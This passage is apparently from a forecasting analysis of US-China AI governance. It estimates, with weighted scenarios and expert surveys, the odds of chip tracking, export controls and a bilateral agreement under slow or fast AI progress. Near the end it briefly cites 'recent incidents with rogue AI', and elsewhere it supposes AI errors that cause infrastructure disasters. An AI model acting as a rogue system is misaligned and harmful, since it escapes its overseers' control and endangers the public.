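Tracking has good odds in both scenarios where fear dominates because it can help catch smugglers and provide records for a later agreement. Export controls are no more likely under fear of AI than in calm times, since Washington might want to offer chips in exchange for inspections. An agreement has a realistic chance only if fear of AI dominates.

The overall chance of each measure is an average of its chances in the three cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose that under slow progress the weights are 0.4 for fear of the rival, 0.1 for fear of AI and 0.5 for neither. The chance of a tracking mandate is then

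**0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.49.**

Fast progress makes calm less likely, but it could increase either fear.

| Scenario | Weights (rival, AI, neither) | Tracking | Export controls | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 4.8% |
| Fast progress, mainly more fear of AI | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 59% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Fast progress, mainly more fear of the rival | 0.75, 0.05, 0.2 | 62% | 60% | 3.4% |

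The chance of chip tracking rises about as much in either fast scenario. The chance of export controls rises much more when fear of the rival grows than when fear of AI grows. The chance of an agreement nearly doubles when fear of AI grows and falls by almost a third when fear of the rival grows. Each 10 percentage points of weight moved from fear of the rival to fear of AI makes an agreement 2.3 percentage points more likely.

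The forecast for any measure also depends on how likely fast progress is. METR (2025), a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported on a survey of experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it 8%. The survey predates the gains of 2026, so both figures may now be too low. If fast progress mainly raises fear of AI, increasing its probability from 20% to 60% raises the overall odds of an agreement from 5.7% to 7.4%.

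### Changing the inputs

The result for tracking depends on the assumption that it is less likely to pass in the calm case. If its chance in that case were above about 63% instead of 30%, fast progress that mainly raised fear of AI would make tracking slightly less likely. The calm-case chance may already have risen, because the mandate is now in the defence package and could pass whatever the political mood. If the chance were 90% in all three cases, the speed of AI progress would not affect whether the mandate passed. Speed could still affect what happens afterwards, such as whether the Commerce Department insists on electronic checks or accepts audits.

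The estimated chance of an agreement depends most on the 25% figure. Someone who thinks verification is years from being ready, or that neither government would ever admit inspectors, might use 5% instead. Fast progress that raised fear of AI would then increase the chance of an agreement only from 2.8% to 3.1%.

The example also assumes that both governments react the same way. If each instead had an independent 30% chance of mainly fearing AI, both would do so only 9% of the time. If the other 21 percentage points went to fear of the rival, the chance of an agreement under fast progress would drop from 9.1% to 4.3%. An incident that both governments can see therefore raises the chance of an agreement more than secret evidence that alarms only one of them.

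Governments can also fear both AI and each other. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that shortly before the September summit, AI governance had become more urgent in the US and China, but each was growing more sceptical of the other's strategy. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, wanted to build up the dialogue because the need for cooperation was growing.

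To allow for this, suppose the weights under fast progress are 0.3 for a mixture of both fears, 0.4 for fear of the rival alone, 0.1 for fear of AI alone and 0.2 for neither. An agreement is then more likely than under slow progress only if its chance in the mixed case is above 3%. Someone who agrees with Sacks might put that chance at 2%, the same as for fear of the rival alone, and conclude that faster progress makes an agreement slightly less likely. If the chance in the mixed case were 10%, the overall chance of an agreement would rise to 6.9%.

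### Which fear would a warning increase?

A warning event is an incident that makes officials take a danger more seriously. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign policy experts about several possible warning events and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, while 53% thought a US-China conflict would fragment it. Most expected fragmentation even without such an event.

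Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, go further and describe an accident as the most likely trigger for change. The survey does not quite support this, because respondents to the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, rated how much each event would shift their estimates if it happened within three years, not how likely it was to be the trigger. Most respondents were also CFR members, and only 3% of those who gave a location were in East Asia and the Pacific, so the results are weak evidence of how Beijing would react.

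The questionnaire also grouped accidents and security incidents in one category, though they could push policy in opposite directions. If an AI system caused a blackout through an error, both governments might worry about their own systems. If Washington blamed a Chinese cyberattack for it, Washington would have a reason to restrict China's access to chips further. The two cases might look the same for the first few days, so policy could depend on which explanation officials believed first and whether the new incident channel worked.

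Forecasters consider such ambiguous events among the most likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey about AI events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected these events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

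An agreement would remain unlikely even if every warning event made fear of AI the dominant mood. Under slow progress, a 16% chance of such an event would then raise the odds of an agreement from 4.8% to about 8%.

A sudden Chinese advance would probably have the opposite effect. Kimi K3 contributed to the rule on rented chips, and a model that clearly overtook the best American ones would frighten Washington more. An American advance could likewise frighten Beijing. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* put the chance at 59% that some state will commit or threaten aggression before 2030 explicitly because of another state's AI advances. However, only about ten people had traded, and a threat alone would count.

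Governments may also act alone against a dangerous model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which finished two days earlier, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The June order did not count as such a block because the models were already public. Experts evidently consider a government acting alone more likely than Metaculus users consider a deal between Washington and Beijing.

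Test results could warn both governments without anyone being hurt, though they are much easier to ignore than a blackout. When each country finds the same danger in its own models, neither has to trust the other's account of it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. It concludes that taking such risks seriously is "no longer one-sided" and recommends starting US-China talks with how to test models.

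### Would slower progress give warnings more time to work?

Governments need time to investigate an incident, agree on what it means and negotiate a response. Suppose that four warnings occur during the development of a dangerous capability, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through, and that an agreement takes two years to negotiate and put into effect. If development takes ten years, even the last warning leaves just enough time. If it takes three years, only the first warning does, because it comes 2.4 years before the capability arrives. That first warning would probably also be the mildest and therefore the least persuasive.

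Faster AI progress can make an agreement less likely even if it raises fear of AI, because it can leave less time to reach one. In the worked example, fast progress that mainly raised fear gave an agreement a 9.1% chance over five years. If the governments had only two years before an agreement came too late, the same yearly chance would give 3.7%, less than the 4.8% under slow progress. A short deadline reduces the odds of export controls much less, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a rule without negotiating with China. The effect on tracking falls in between, because Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirement.

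The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on that scale happened.

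The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in September that faster AI development and recent incidents with rogue AI made US-China talks critical, and that there were signs of an opening for them. Faster progress may lead officials to start talks sooner but leave them less time to agree on anything they can verify.

Slower progress also gives the two countries more time to compete. China could use the years to build up its own chipmaking, which might make Washington more afraid. Fast progress could calm Washington by leaving China no time to catch up before the decisive advances, though this argument would be more convincing if the American lead were several years. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the lead to be about two months at the start of 2027, on each of three measures. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months is longer but still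 gives Washington little reason to feel safe.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. A year's delay while AI is still fairly harmless would produce few new warnings and give both countries another year to build chips. The same delay after a serious incident, but before much more dangerous systems exist, would give investigators time to find the cause and give negotiators something specific to prevent.
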